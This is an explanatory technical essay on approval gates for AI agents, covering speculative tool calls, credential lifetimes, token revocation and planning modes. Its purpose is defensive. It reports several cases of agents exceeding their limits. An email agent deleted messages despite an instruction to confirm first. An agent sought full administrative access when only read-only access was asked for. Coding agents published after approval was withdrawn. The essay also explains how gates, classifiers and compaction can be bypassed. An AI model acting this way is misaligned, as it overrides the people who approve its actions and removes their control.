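In two-phase commit, the coordinator sends the prepare request when the work is finished. A database votes on a fixed set of changes, and nobody can add another to the transaction afterwards. An agent that keeps working while its approval request is pending can still make changes. If the trip agent books an airport transfer for 80 euros at 10:00 and no gate covers transfers, the person who answers at 11:00 is deciding about a trip that has changed since the request.

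Mohammadi and colleagues close this gap with an operation they call sealing. Once every tool call in a group has finished, the software that runs the agent seals the group, declaring it complete. If a tool then reports a further effect, the system rejects it and aborts the whole group. In the trip example, the late transfer would cancel the pending request, and the agent would have to submit a new request that included the transfer. The rule depends on every effect passing through the system, because the system can't reject a booking that the agent makes by another route.

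Bindschaedler and colleagues tie each approval to a stored digital fingerprint of the exact item the reviewer approved, so any later change invalidates the approval. An agent therefore cannot add a line of code to a pull request after the review and merge it under the old approval. Chen and colleagues similarly limit each approval to one action, one destination and one period of time. These rules reproduce part of what the vote achieves in two-phase commit, and a developer can adopt them without help from outside services.

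### Two irreversible actions under one approval

Suppose the group has tickets for a concert on Friday but wants to go on Saturday instead. The agent asks for approval to return the Friday tickets to the box office, which resells them immediately, and to buy non-refundable Saturday tickets from a different seller. The person approves both with one click. The box office takes back the Friday tickets, and then the other seller reports that Saturday has sold out.

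The group now has no tickets, an outcome nobody approved. If the agent had bought the Saturday tickets first and the box office had then refused the return, the group would have paid for both evenings. That is probably better than having no tickets, so the order is worth choosing carefully, but either order can leave the group with an outcome nobody approved.

More careful agent software cannot solve this, because it has to send one request first, and after that request has taken effect, the other company can still refuse the second. Checking beforehand that Saturday tickets are available is not enough, since another customer can buy them a second later. Mohammadi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own system, which releases approved irreversible effects one after another, retries a failed one a limited number of times, and then stops and records what went out and what did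 not. They note that other workflow software has the same limit, and that only a commit protocol on the services' side removes it.

With two actions, a prepare step at one of the services can be enough. If the Saturday seller offers a hold, the agent can take it, return the Friday tickets, and then confirm the Saturday purchase. If the box office refuses the return, the agent releases the hold and the group keeps its Friday tickets. This works only if the hold lasts until the return is complete and the seller honours it. If neither service can make such a promise, one action can still succeed and the other fail.

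Sometimes a response doesn't show whether an action succeeded. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests how agents handle this with a simulated conference trip. The first booking returns the status "submitted", with a message that the operator has received the request but not confirmed the result. The ticket exists in only one of the test's two versions, but the message is the same in both. An agent that books again may end up with two tickets, and one that carries on may have none. The agent can avoid both problems by checking the list of bookings first.

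Where a service offers no such list, the software can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and not act on it twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive this key from the approval record, so that a retry after a failure counts as the same approved action. They add that whether the action happens exactly once still depends on how the key is handled where the software meets the service. For example, a seller that ignores the key will treat the retry as a new order.

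## Can a read-only lookup have consequences?

The fare lookup at 09:00 only retrieved information, whereas the flight hold and the hotel reservation required another company to act. Most developers would let the lookup run without approval, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. When the person refused at 11:00, the lookup had left nothing to undo on the travel sites. But the sites had already received the route, the dates and the number of travellers, and the person could not take that information back by refusing.

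Researchers who study speculative execution disagree about whether a read-only lookup is harmless. In speculative execution, an agent runs likely next steps before it knows whether it needs them.

### Reads as free to discard

Speculative execution comes from processor design. A processor that reaches a branch in a program predicts which way the program will go, computes ahead, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Agent software can do the same with tool calls. While the model is still generating its next step, the software predicts that the step will need hotel prices and requests them. If the prediction is right, the prices are ready when the model makes the call.

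*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang et al., 2026) applies this to voice assistants, which have about a second to reply before a conversation feels slow. The agent calls tools while the user is still speaking. Developers mark read-only tools as safe to run early, and the software holds all other tools until the request is complete. If the user's later words make a lookup pointless, the software drops the result. With commercial cloud models, the whole method made agents 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

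Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives explicit rules for which steps an agent may run on a guess. A step is admissible if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no side effects, as with text generation or a read-only tool call.
- It is idempotent, so that the corrected run overwrites the mistaken one.
- The software can stage its effect and release it only after confirming the guess.

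Sending an email or charging a card meets none of these, so the agent must wait however much time it could save. For admissible steps, a formula weighs the time saved against the money wasted:

EV = P · L · λ − (1 − P) · C

Here P is the probability that the result will be useful, L is the number of seconds saved, λ is the value of a second, and C is the price of the step. Suppose a fare lookup has a 50 percent chance of being useful, would save 2 seconds worth 3 cents each, and costs 1 cent. Its expected value is 2.5 cents, which passes even the strictest threshold in Fareed's method, so the agent runs the lookup. The formula does not account for the information the lookup reveals to the travel site.

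The rules are also in tension with their justification. Fareed argues that discarding a wrong guess is sound only if it left "no observable trace outside the runtime" (the software that runs the agent). Yet the first condition allows every lookup, on the grounds that discarding one costs only tokens, the units of text that model providers bill for. A lookup can still leave a trace outside the runtime, such as an entry in a travel site's log.

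In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent execute reads, but not writes, without prior review. In their system, SpecAgent, a small model drafts the steps and a large one reviews them. The small model executes reads immediately and stops at the first action that would change something. If it reaches a set limit of six or eight steps without such an action, the reads enter the agent's history unreviewed. They reason that the software can delete a mistaken read from the history but cannot undo a change to an outside record. In an appendix, they acknowledge that an outside service may keep traces of a rejected read, such as access logs, and they limit their guarantee to actions classed as state-changing. The guarantee is sound, but it does not cover information that a read discloses to the outside service.

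Other work makes the same assumption more casually. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes web search and file access as "cheap and stateless". In *ETA*, Mitra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call speculation lossless because the agent never sees the result of a wrong guess. But the company that answered the query has still seen the query.

### Ghost tool calls

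In *Ghost Tool Calls* (June 2026), Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues challenged this assumption, arguing that a query discloses information when the software issues it and that no later rollback can retract the disclosure. All four authors had also worked on Atomix, the system that cancels an agent's reservations when a workflow fails.

The paper's main example is a user who asks about the penalty for breaking a lease early. The agent searches for tenants' rights and uses the result. Guessing what the user might need next, it also searches for available apartments and asks another service for personal loan rates, but uses neither result. The user has said nothing about moving or needing money, yet two companies have received queries suggesting both.

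The paper defines the problem by comparing two lists of calls. The issued trace, S, contains every call that the software sent. The committed trace, C, contains only those whose results or effects it ended up using. A ghost tool call is a speculative call that the agent abandoned but that somebody outside could observe. For an observer i, O<sub>i</sub>(S) is what that observer actually recorded, and O<sub>i</sub>(C) is what it would have recorded if the agent had sent only the committed calls from the start. The extra exposure is the difference:

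Δ<sub>i</sub> = O<sub>i</sub>(S) \ O<sub>i</sub>(C)

In the example, the extra exposure is the apartment search for the search company and the whole query for the loan service, which would have received nothing without speculation.

If an observer keeps its own records outside the software's control, the software cannot remove an abandoned call from them after choosing a branch. *Ghost Tool Calls* adds that a read can disclose something even when its text is harmless. For example, a request to a hospital's oncology collection suggests cancer regardless of its wording. The timing and size of requests can also reveal information.

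### Applying the definitions to the fare lookup

Suppose the trip agent asks a travel site at 09:00 for six seats to Porto on 8 May, returning on 11 May. It also asks for fares to Seville on the same dates, guessing that it might need them. It then builds its proposal around Porto.

The Seville query is a ghost call whether the person approves or refuses, but the Porto query is not, because the agent used those fares in its proposal. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, commitment happens when the agent settles on a branch, before the approval gate, while for the approver it happens at the gate. If C contains only the calls that belong to an approved trip, a refusal leaves C empty and adds the Porto query to the extra exposure.

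By that measure, the lookup does have a lasting effect, because the travel site has a record that somebody wanted six seats to Porto that weekend. The flight hold five minutes later may have attached a name to the request. This hardly matters for an ordinary holiday, but it matters more if the six travellers are lawyers on their way to negotiate a takeover.

### A check before the query leaves

*Ghost Tool Calls* considers five kinds of observer: the company that answers the query, anyone who can watch the network, anyone who can read the agent software's logs, other customers who share a cache with the user, and auditors. It assumes that the planning model and the company that serves it can be trusted, which is a large exception because a remote model provider sees the user's request before any check runs.

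The proposed remedy is to check every call before it leaves the trusted software. Developers label each call by its destination, how sensitive its contents are, and how likely the agent is to need it. The software then chooses one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the software does | Applied to the Seville query |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Sends the call unchanged | The site receives the city, dates and party size |
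| Rewrite | Replaces sensitive details with general ones | The site receives a request for typical May fares to Spain |
| Shadow | Uses a trusted local substitute | The agent reads fares saved last week |
| Defer | Waits until the agent selects that branch | The query leaves only if the agent chooses Seville |
| Block | Drops the call | The site receives nothing |

A call with a missing label is deferred or blocked. The paper proves that forbidden details stay out of the extra exposure if every call passes through the check, the labels are correct, and the rewrites and substitutes remove what they should. The prototype does not meet the condition on labels. Its labeller gave every argument the most sensitive label without inspecting it, and scored 0.10 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure for that task. Labelling too strictly is the safer error, but the labeller also marked the addresses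 of individual user records as public.

### What the experiments found

Each test task had a hidden sensitive topic, such as a health or employment problem. The agent could use web search, document retrieval, a calendar, customer records and email search. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then received only what the service providers would have seen and picked the topic from a list. The percentages below show how often it was right.

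| Test | No speculation | Unrestricted speculation | Read-only tools only | Rewriting | Local substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks with a fixed plan | 44% | 97% | 97% | 53% | 42% |
| 30 tasks planned by a language model | 34% | 49% | 49% | 4% | 0% |
| 150 tasks, with identical candidate calls under every rule | 8% | 10% | 12% | 3% | 0% |

Random guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time with 30 topics and less than 1 percent with 150. Removing sensitive text from the records afterwards made almost no difference in any of the tests, as the argument implies.

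The read-only column illustrates the argument, but it is less informative than it looks. All five tools only read, so a rule that permits reads was almost certain to allow them all.

It is also uncertain how much speculation adds. It raised the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in the fixed-plan test but by only about 2 in the largest test, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The paper attributes this gap to the fixed plan, which isolates the effect of the abandoned calls. The fixed-plan test is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists, but its 30 handwritten tasks cannot show how often ordinary requests lead to revealing guesses.

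Local substitutes reached zero partly because the software also used them for calls the agent committed to, so the providers never received those queries either. In a separate test of 30 tasks, a language model rated the answers about equally good under every rule, with success rates between 77 and 83 percent. That result depends on good substitutes, and a week-old fare is too outdated for someone about to spend 2,400 euros.

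An observer who could see only network traffic did little better than chance, at 4 percent. But the web addresses in the test did not reveal a topic, and real research agents behave differently. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports that such agents visit 70 to 140 websites per request. The paper's attack recovered over 73 percent of the content of users' requests, by the paper's own measure of similarity, using only the sites' names and the timing of the visits. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN or similar protection.

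### Queries that the agent needed

Even without speculation, the observing model identified the topic in 34 to 44 percent of the 30-task trials. Those queries were necessary for the task, so a rule aimed only at abandoned calls would not block them.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of disclosure with 1,001 chains of research questions, most of which combine a company's private documents with web searches. In one example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's online traffic growth in 2020, and then for the year in which some other quantity was 15 percent. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the supermarket's traffic grew by 15 percent, a figure from its internal files.

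An observer who saw only the web queries could work out at least part of a private fact in 34.0 percent of one small model's runs. Instructing the model to protect private information reduced this rate to 25.5 percent, while training it only to answer better raised the rate to 51.8 percent. Training for both accuracy and privacy lowered the rate to 6.5 percent, and the model still answered more chains correctly than before. Gurung and colleagues call their set-up a stress test because the observer sees every query in order, whereas a single search company may see only some.

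An agent can disclose a secret through the options it selects on a website, without typing the secret. *AgentTell* (2026) gave browser agents a fact about the user and instructed them to keep it private. In 61.1 percent of 7,630 sessions, the agents still selected the website option that matched it. When they held a different secret, they selected that option only 1.2 percent of the time.

### Where the assumption is reasonable

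Reading a file on the user's own computer has almost no consequences if the model also runs there, since no outsider receives the request. The same applies to a company's own database if everyone who can read its logs is allowed to know what the agent is working on. It is easy to overlook that internal logs can also reveal the topic. In one test in *Ghost Tool Calls*, a model given the agent software's logs identified the topic 24 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a model given the providers' records. An employee who asks an agent about medical leave may care more about a colleague in IT finding out than about a search company finding out.

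Read-only lookups on most outside services can have consequences, even when the agent is certain to discard the answer. Isolation doesn't prevent them. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs guessed actions in disposable copies of the agent's working environment, but its method covers only the file system, so discarding the copy doesn't remove a lookup from an airline's log.

It also fails when queries are metered. In the 150-task test, unrestricted speculation sent providers an average of 7.95 calls per task, compared with 1.00 when the software deferred guesses with an estimated chance of being useful below 70 percent. At an assumed price of 1 cent per query, 1,000 tasks would cost about 80 euros instead of 10. If a service limits the number of requests, guesses can also delay other work that needs the same allowance. Fareed acknowledges that the formula leaves out this delay.

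### What a gate would have to cover

To prevent disclosure, a gate would have to cover every outgoing query, including those the agent needs to write its proposal, as well as less obvious routes such as automatic retries and the usage data that software sends to its maker. A gate on the purchase, or on every tool that changes something, doesn't cover these queries or routes.

Asking a person to approve each query would take many prompts. The planner in *Ghost Tool Calls* typically proposed eight speculative calls per task, and a research agent that visits 100 websites could need 100 approvals. Even an attentive approver might accept three harmless-looking queries that together reveal a company's figures, so the gate would have to show what each service has already received.

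Giving up speculation itself adds little time by comparison. In a test where each task needed at least three lookups, speculation cut the median time from 5.00 to 4.38 seconds. On a customer-service benchmark, Mitra and colleagues found that tools accounted for only 4.1 percent of the running time, so running them early could make the agent at most 1.043 times as fast. *SPORK* (2026) predicts that tools' share of the running time will grow as models get faster.

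Reviewing reads slows tasks down even when no person is involved. When Wang, Liu and colleagues had the large model review every batch of steps, including reads, it made more than three times as many calls, tasks took at least 2.5 times as long, and the success rate fell. If a person has to approve a single query and takes 95 minutes to answer, the task takes 95 minutes longer.

A developer can reduce this to one prompt by asking about the scope of the search. At 09:00 the agent could ask whether it may send the destination, dates and party size to two named travel sites, and the software could then block anything outside that permission. To answer, the approver only needs to know whether the trip is a secret, not what the fare is. If it is a secret, the agent can look up typical fares across the whole month and propose the trip with a rougher price estimate.

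## What happens to credentials and permissions obtained before approval?

The trip agent stored an access token for the travel account at 09:20, five minutes before it asked for approval. The refusal at 11:00 stopped the purchase, but the agent's software could still use the account. This access is an effect of storing the token, even if the agent never uses it. It is easy to overlook because a stored token creates no obligation and removes nobody's options.

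The gate in the example sits on the purchase tool in the agent's own software. The travel company has no record of the gate, and its server accepts any request with a valid token. If the agent can also run shell commands or control a browser, it may be able to buy the trip without going through the gate. This is a realistic risk because a refused agent often tries another approach. Standing permissions increase the risk. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 percent of users have either run Claude Code without permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

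Other people may be able to use the token too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents usually get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A bearer secret works for whoever holds it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists leaked logs, memory scraping and local interception as ways an attacker might obtain one, and refusing a purchase does not remove a copy of the token from a log.

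People leave applications connected to their accounts for years, usually without harm, but someone who has just refused a purchase may reasonably think the agent can no longer make it.

### The life of a token

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the standard that most delegated access on the web follows. Before such standards, a user who wanted one service to fetch data from another had to hand over a password. The password gave access to the whole account, and the user could revoke one service's access only by changing the password, which cut off the others too. With OAuth, a user can let a printing service fetch photos from a photo-sharing site without giving it the password. The printing service receives an access token, which has a scope (the kinds of access it permits) and a lifetime.

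Suppose the user connected the travel account to the agent in January, for an earlier trip. The token then passes through the following stages.

| Stage | What happens | Does the purchase prompt cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent's software asks for permission to view, reserve and buy | No |
| Consent | The user logs in on the travel company's page and agrees | No, the user agreed in January |
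| Issue | The company's server sends an access token and usually a refresh token | No |
| Storage | The agent's software keeps both tokens | No |
| Use | The software attaches the access token to its requests | Only when the agent calls the purchase tool |
| Refresh | The software exchanges the refresh token for a new access token | No |
| Expiry | The access token stops working | No |
| Revocation | The server cancels a token when the software asks it to | No, unless a developer has made refusal trigger it |

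The consent page in January was also an approval gate, but it covered access to an account, and the prompt at 09:25 covered one trip. Neither covered whether the agent should keep the ability to buy trips if the user refused this one.

A refresh token makes that ability last. If an access token works for an hour, the one the software obtained and stored at 09:20 expired at 10:20, well before the refusal. But the software also has the refresh token from January and can exchange it for a new access token without showing the user anything. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) warns that refresh tokens are attractive to attackers because they represent everything the user granted to that client. It recommends that unused refresh tokens eventually expire, but leaves the period to the server.

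The agent's software may also request more access than the task needs. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, makes authorization optional. When developers use it over the web, a tool's server should indicate which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the agent's software requests every scope the server lists. The specification's rationale is that general-purpose software can't judge which scopes matter, so the user and the authorization server should decide. Limiting access then depends heavily on a consent page that users may see only once.

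Permissions also accumulate. When a token lacks a scope, the software requests a new token that covers the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. An agent that needed to view fares in January, reserve seats in March and buy tickets in May would request all three permissions in May. The Model Context Protocol specification calls for this so that the agent keeps permissions it needs for other operations. It includes no step that narrows the token when a task ends or a person refuses approval.

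### Asking for access after approval

The simplest remedy is to withhold the purchasing credential from the agent until the person approves, so that a refusal leaves nothing to revoke. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that software should decide whether the agent is authorized at each tool call, rather than rely on a broad credential granted at the start. In their view, holding a credential doesn't settle whether the agent may perform a particular action for a particular person.

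An agent often needs some access to prepare its proposal, for example to read the travellers' saved details. A developer can grant viewing access early and buying access late. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends this division, with software starting from a small set of low-risk permissions and requesting more when the agent first attempts a privileged operation. If the approval gate comes before that attempt, a refused agent never requests buying access.

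The guidance is less strict about how much to request at that point. It lets a server include permissions it expects the agent to need soon, which saves prompts, but lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a common mistake. For the trip, permission to buy could arguably count as something the agent will need soon, but a developer who wants a refusal to prevent the purchase should leave it out.

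If credentials are issued only after the person approves, the login may fail or require a code from a phone in another room while the flight hold runs out. That risk is probably acceptable for a 2,400-euro purchase, but less so for an agent that posts dozens of small updates an hour.

The order of steps matters within the software too. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports that Claude Code sent requests containing the user's API key, a secret that gives access to a paid account, before the user had answered the prompt about whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this error in December 2025. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns of a similar error on consent pages. The software stores a random value and later uses it to check that a login belongs to a request the user approved. If it stores this value before the user approves, an attacker can bypass the consent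 page.

### One action and a short life

A credential can also be so narrow that it allows little after a refusal. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* recommends restricting each access token to a particular server and to certain resources and actions, with the server checking these limits on every request. A token restricted to viewing fares can't be used to buy a flight. But a token that permits "purchases" could be used to buy a trip to Seville as well as the one to Porto, whatever the approver decides about Porto.

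Cordon, the transaction system by Chen and colleagues, applies a stricter rule. Before anything commits, the agent's authority must fit the task's intent, the resource, the destination, the capability and the time period. Authority to reserve flights to Porto on Monday morning would not cover a purchase, another city or Monday afternoon. If someone changes the agent's authority, Cordon starts a new transaction instead of extending the old one. The rule applies only to operations that pass through Cordon, so it doesn't make a token at the travel company expire sooner.

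In August 2026 Anthropic described a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to obtain a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check that reviews tool calls in place of a person blocked the attempt. The only harm would have been the excess authority, since the agent had not yet used it. A human approver would have needed to notice that the role didn't match the request, and in Anthropic's study reviewers missed most dangerous commands.

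A still narrower credential permits one exact action, once. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes this design for cases where one service records approvals and another makes the change. The approval service issues an expiring grant for the exact action, and the other service marks it as spent in the same operation that makes the change. For the trip, the grant would name the flights, the hotel and the price of 2,400 euros. A second purchase with the same grant would fail, even if the agent's software restored an older copy of the run in which the approval looks unused, because the service that makes the purchase keeps its own record of the spent grant.

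Santos-Grueiro found evidence that current products need this kind of binding. In 12 of 17 published and since-corrected security faults in three agent products, an approval did not cover what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten. The added check takes less than a millisecond on average, but it is harder to get the service that makes the change to run the check. An airline, for example, would have to alter its booking system.

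*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) addresses tasks that several agents share, such as planning a holiday and making the reservations. Each agent can pass on only a limited part of its own authority, so a hotel agent need never hold permission to buy flights. The proposal leaves revocation as an open design question, which would apply to every agent holding a token if the trip were refused.

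### Keeping the secret away from the model

A broker is a separate program that holds the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. The model requests an operation, and the broker checks the request and contacts the service. The credential never enters the prompt, so the model can't copy it into a message or a log. The Cordon prototype has parts of this arrangement. It blocks network access by default and routes traffic from tools that need the network through a local proxy, which has a list of permitted hosts and set routes for credentials.

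*Agent Authenticator* proposes a stronger version in which hardware holds the keys, so nobody can export them. A person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and can also approve individual actions from another device. Each record links an action to the credential and the person who authorised it. According to the paper, existing protection relies on controls "that the agent itself can be talked out of".

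A broker prevents theft of the secret but doesn't by itself prevent the agent from using it. If the broker buys whatever the agent requests, an agent that was refused approval can still buy the trip by reaching the broker another way. The broker itself therefore has to check for approval. It is a better place for the gate than the purchase tool because every route to the travel account, including shell commands and the browser, then goes through the broker. This works only if the agent has no other copy of the credential, such as a password saved in the browser.

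### Revoking on refusal

If the person refuses after the agent has obtained a token, the agent's software can ask the issuing server to cancel it. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) define this request in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. They had in mind users who log out or uninstall an application, and wanted to keep permissions from staying valid without the user's knowledge. A refused task can also leave behind valid permissions that the user doesn't know about.

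The standard requires servers that implement it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. This is because some access tokens contain all the information a service needs to check them, so the service never contacts the issuer and doesn't learn of the revocation. *Token Revocation*, from the documentation of the printing service ezeep, states that ezeep's access tokens, which expire after an hour at most, can't be revoked. *Revoke Token*, from the email service Resend, documents the same restriction on revocation.

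Suppose the trip agent refreshed its access token at 10:50, and the travel company follows the same rules as ezeep. When the person refuses at 11:00, the software immediately revokes the refresh token, but the access token can still be used to buy a trip until 11:50. ezeep forbids the software from using the token then, but that works only if the software obeys. Even where a server can revoke access tokens, the revocation may reach some of its machines later than others. If the server responds that it is temporarily unavailable, the software must assume that the token still exists and retry later.

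Revocation can also remove too much, because the server may cancel related tokens and the user's whole original grant. In the example, refusing the trip to Porto could disconnect an account that the user has relied on since January and may still want the agent to use for other travel. This could happen while another agent is changing a different booking. Separate permission for each task avoids this, because the software can revoke one task's permission without affecting anything else.

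Withdrawing permission stops an action only if the permission is checked when the action happens. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that fixed bugs and then tried to publish the result to the live system after approval to do so had been withdrawn. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, all twelve unauthorised publications by GPT, Fable and Sonnet models went through. When it also checked the approval as part of publishing, none did. In eleven of twelve cases where the agents had not been told of the withdrawal, they then published to a test environment, which the instructions named as a fallback and which they had separate permission to use.

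In a separate set of 18 tasks, the models were given the rule about authorisation but no signal that anything had changed. All five usually finished with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. Software that revokes a token should therefore also notify the agent, but the notice can't replace the check.

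Revoking the token also does not undo what the agent has already done with it. If the agent used it at 09:21 to copy the travellers' passport numbers into its notes, the numbers are still there after the server cancels every token.

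## Do planning modes keep agents from acting early?

A planning mode includes a plan gate. Until a person approves the plan, the agent is supposed to investigate and write the plan without changing anything.

Whether a planning mode keeps an agent from acting early depends on how the agent is restrained. A developer can tell the model not to act, withhold the tools that change things, or run the planning in an isolated copy of the user's environment. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) similarly distinguishes instructions, which are only advice to the agent, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which are enforced limits. Soldani considers confusion between these layers the most common cause of losing control of an agent.

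### Telling the model not to act

An instruction to wait is easy to write, but it works only if the model follows it. Every tool stays available, so the agent can do anything before approval that it could do afterwards.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, told an email agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Yue's account that she couldn't stop the agent by phone and ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. A speaker at a trade fair in early March said it deleted her entire inbox, which seems to be an exaggeration.

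The likely cause is compaction, a routine feature of agent software. Everything a model works with, including the conversation and the emails it reads, has to fit into a limited space called the context window. When that space fills up, the software compresses older material, and details can be lost. According to Tom's Hardware, the size of the inbox made it almost inevitable that an instruction given only in the chat would eventually be lost this way. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox and later called the move to the real one a "rookie mistake". The trial couldn't reveal the problem because a small inbox leaves the instruction in place.

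Adding a second model to check the first doesn't remove this weakness. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. If the user has asked the agent not to deploy anything before a review, the classifier blocks deployments. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching tool calls in every mode. A similar rule against deletion would have protected Yue's inbox regardless of what remained in the context window.

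### Withholding the tools that change things

The second method relies on the harness, which decides what tools the model can use. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source programming agent that works this way. When a task needs a plan, the main agent starts a second agent, the Planner, which can read files, search code and list folders. The Planner has no tools for editing the project, so it cannot request an edit that a permission check would have to catch. It does save its plan to a file in a scratch folder. The main agent then shows that file to the user, who approves the plan or asks for a revision.

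An earlier version of OpenDev switched the main agent into a restricted mode instead. The agent sometimes failed to leave that mode and stayed read-only until somebody intervened. Bui's replacement solves this problem but leaves the main agent with all its tools throughout. The Planner's short list of tools doesn't stop the main agent from editing a file before it starts the Planner or while the user is still reading the plan. OpenDev has other safeguards, including an approval system for individual actions, but that system catches less when the user has set it to approve more actions automatically.

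The method also depends on which tools the developer counts as read-only. *What is Plan mode?*, from the documentation for Continue, another programming tool, describes a mode that withholds file edits and terminal commands but still lets the agent fetch web pages and use every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol. If a user had connected an email account and a booking service that way, an agent planning the group trip in this mode could place the flight hold and message the guests, unless another setting prevented it.

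Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar mode as read-only, with no file changes or "destructive" commands allowed. It is unclear from this wording whether the agent can run commands that have an effect but destroy nothing, such as one that sends data to another service.

Withholding more tools makes planning safer, but it can also make the plan worse. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most timed-out payments went through, so the requested module would charge customers twice. An agent has to read those records to propose a safe change.

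Liu and colleagues tested a planning phase in which the harness withholds the tools for editing and submitting. The agent can still read files, replay recorded events, run experiments and ask the project's owner questions. The experiments are scripts that run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. Without the sandbox, a script could change files even though the agent has no editing tool. The questions do reach a person, but here it is the one who assigned the task.

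In this design, the harness restores the full set of tools when the agent saves its plan, and execution begins. The planning phase limits when the agent can act, but it has no approval gate where a person could refuse the plan.

The planning phase did not improve the work either. Liu and colleagues gave three models 64 tasks whose instructions left out some of the requirements. Adding the phase lowered the share of tasks completed at the first attempt from 21.9 to 17.2 percent for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0 to 21.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while GPT-5.6-Luna stayed at 3.1 percent. These differences amount to three tasks at most. The average share of requirements met, a more sensitive measure, fell by more than 11 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and rose by about 4 for GPT-5.6-Luna. Agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. On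 this evidence, better results are unlikely to justify a planning phase, so the argument for it has to be the control it gives the user.

### Plan mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's plan mode combines the first two methods. It tells the model to research and propose changes without making them, and in most sessions the software also blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Plan mode treats shell commands differently because the agent uses them to explore. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* summarizes what runs without asking the user as reads and, when auto mode is available, commands that the classifier approves.

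The details depend on how the user started the session:

| Session | Edits before approval | Shell commands before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive terminal session in which the user can switch off permission checks | The software does not block them | They run without a prompt or a classifier check, with a few exceptions |
| Auto mode is available, with default settings | The software blocks them | The classifier approves or blocks each command, with a few exceptions |
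| Auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned it off for planning | The software blocks them | Commands outside a built-in read-only list need the user's approval |

In the first row, plan mode is little more than an instruction. This applies whenever the user started the session with the option to switch the checks off, even if they never used it.

In the second row, the limit on commands depends on the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's list of what the classifier generally allows by default includes file operations in the project folder, installing a project's declared dependencies, and sending credentials to the service they belong to. If the same defaults apply during planning, an exploratory command could install software or log in to a service before the user has seen a plan. Anthropic cautions that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. The rules also change between versions. For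 a few releases, most sessions required the user's approval for every command outside the read-only list, whether or not auto mode was available.

Users can accidentally approve a plan when they mean to leave plan mode. Pressing Shift+Tab during planning leaves the mode without approving anything, but pressing it once the finished plan is on the screen approves the plan. To leave without approving at that point, a user has to press Escape first.

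When users approve a plan, they also choose how its edits will be reviewed. They can review each edit by hand or let auto mode take over, and in a session that started with permission checks switched off, one option removes all further prompts. The same click can therefore approve a plan and remove later approval gates, whatever the user thought of the individual steps.

### Planning in an isolated copy

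The third method lets the agent make changes, but only in a copy that nobody depends on. The software copies the files or the database, and the operating system or a virtual machine confines the agent to that copy, where it can edit, test and delete. The changes are staged effects until the software transfers them to the original, which it can do if the person approves. If the person refuses, the software deletes the copy.

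The boundary holds even if the model ignores its instructions or a developer labels a tool wrongly. What it does let through is mostly network traffic. Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no network access by default. The agent has to name the sites a command needs, and if the classifier approves them, the sandbox allows access to those sites for that command only. The command can then send real requests to outside companies, with all the consequences a lookup can have. Copying the user's files may also copy passwords or tokens, which still work from inside the copy if the network is open.

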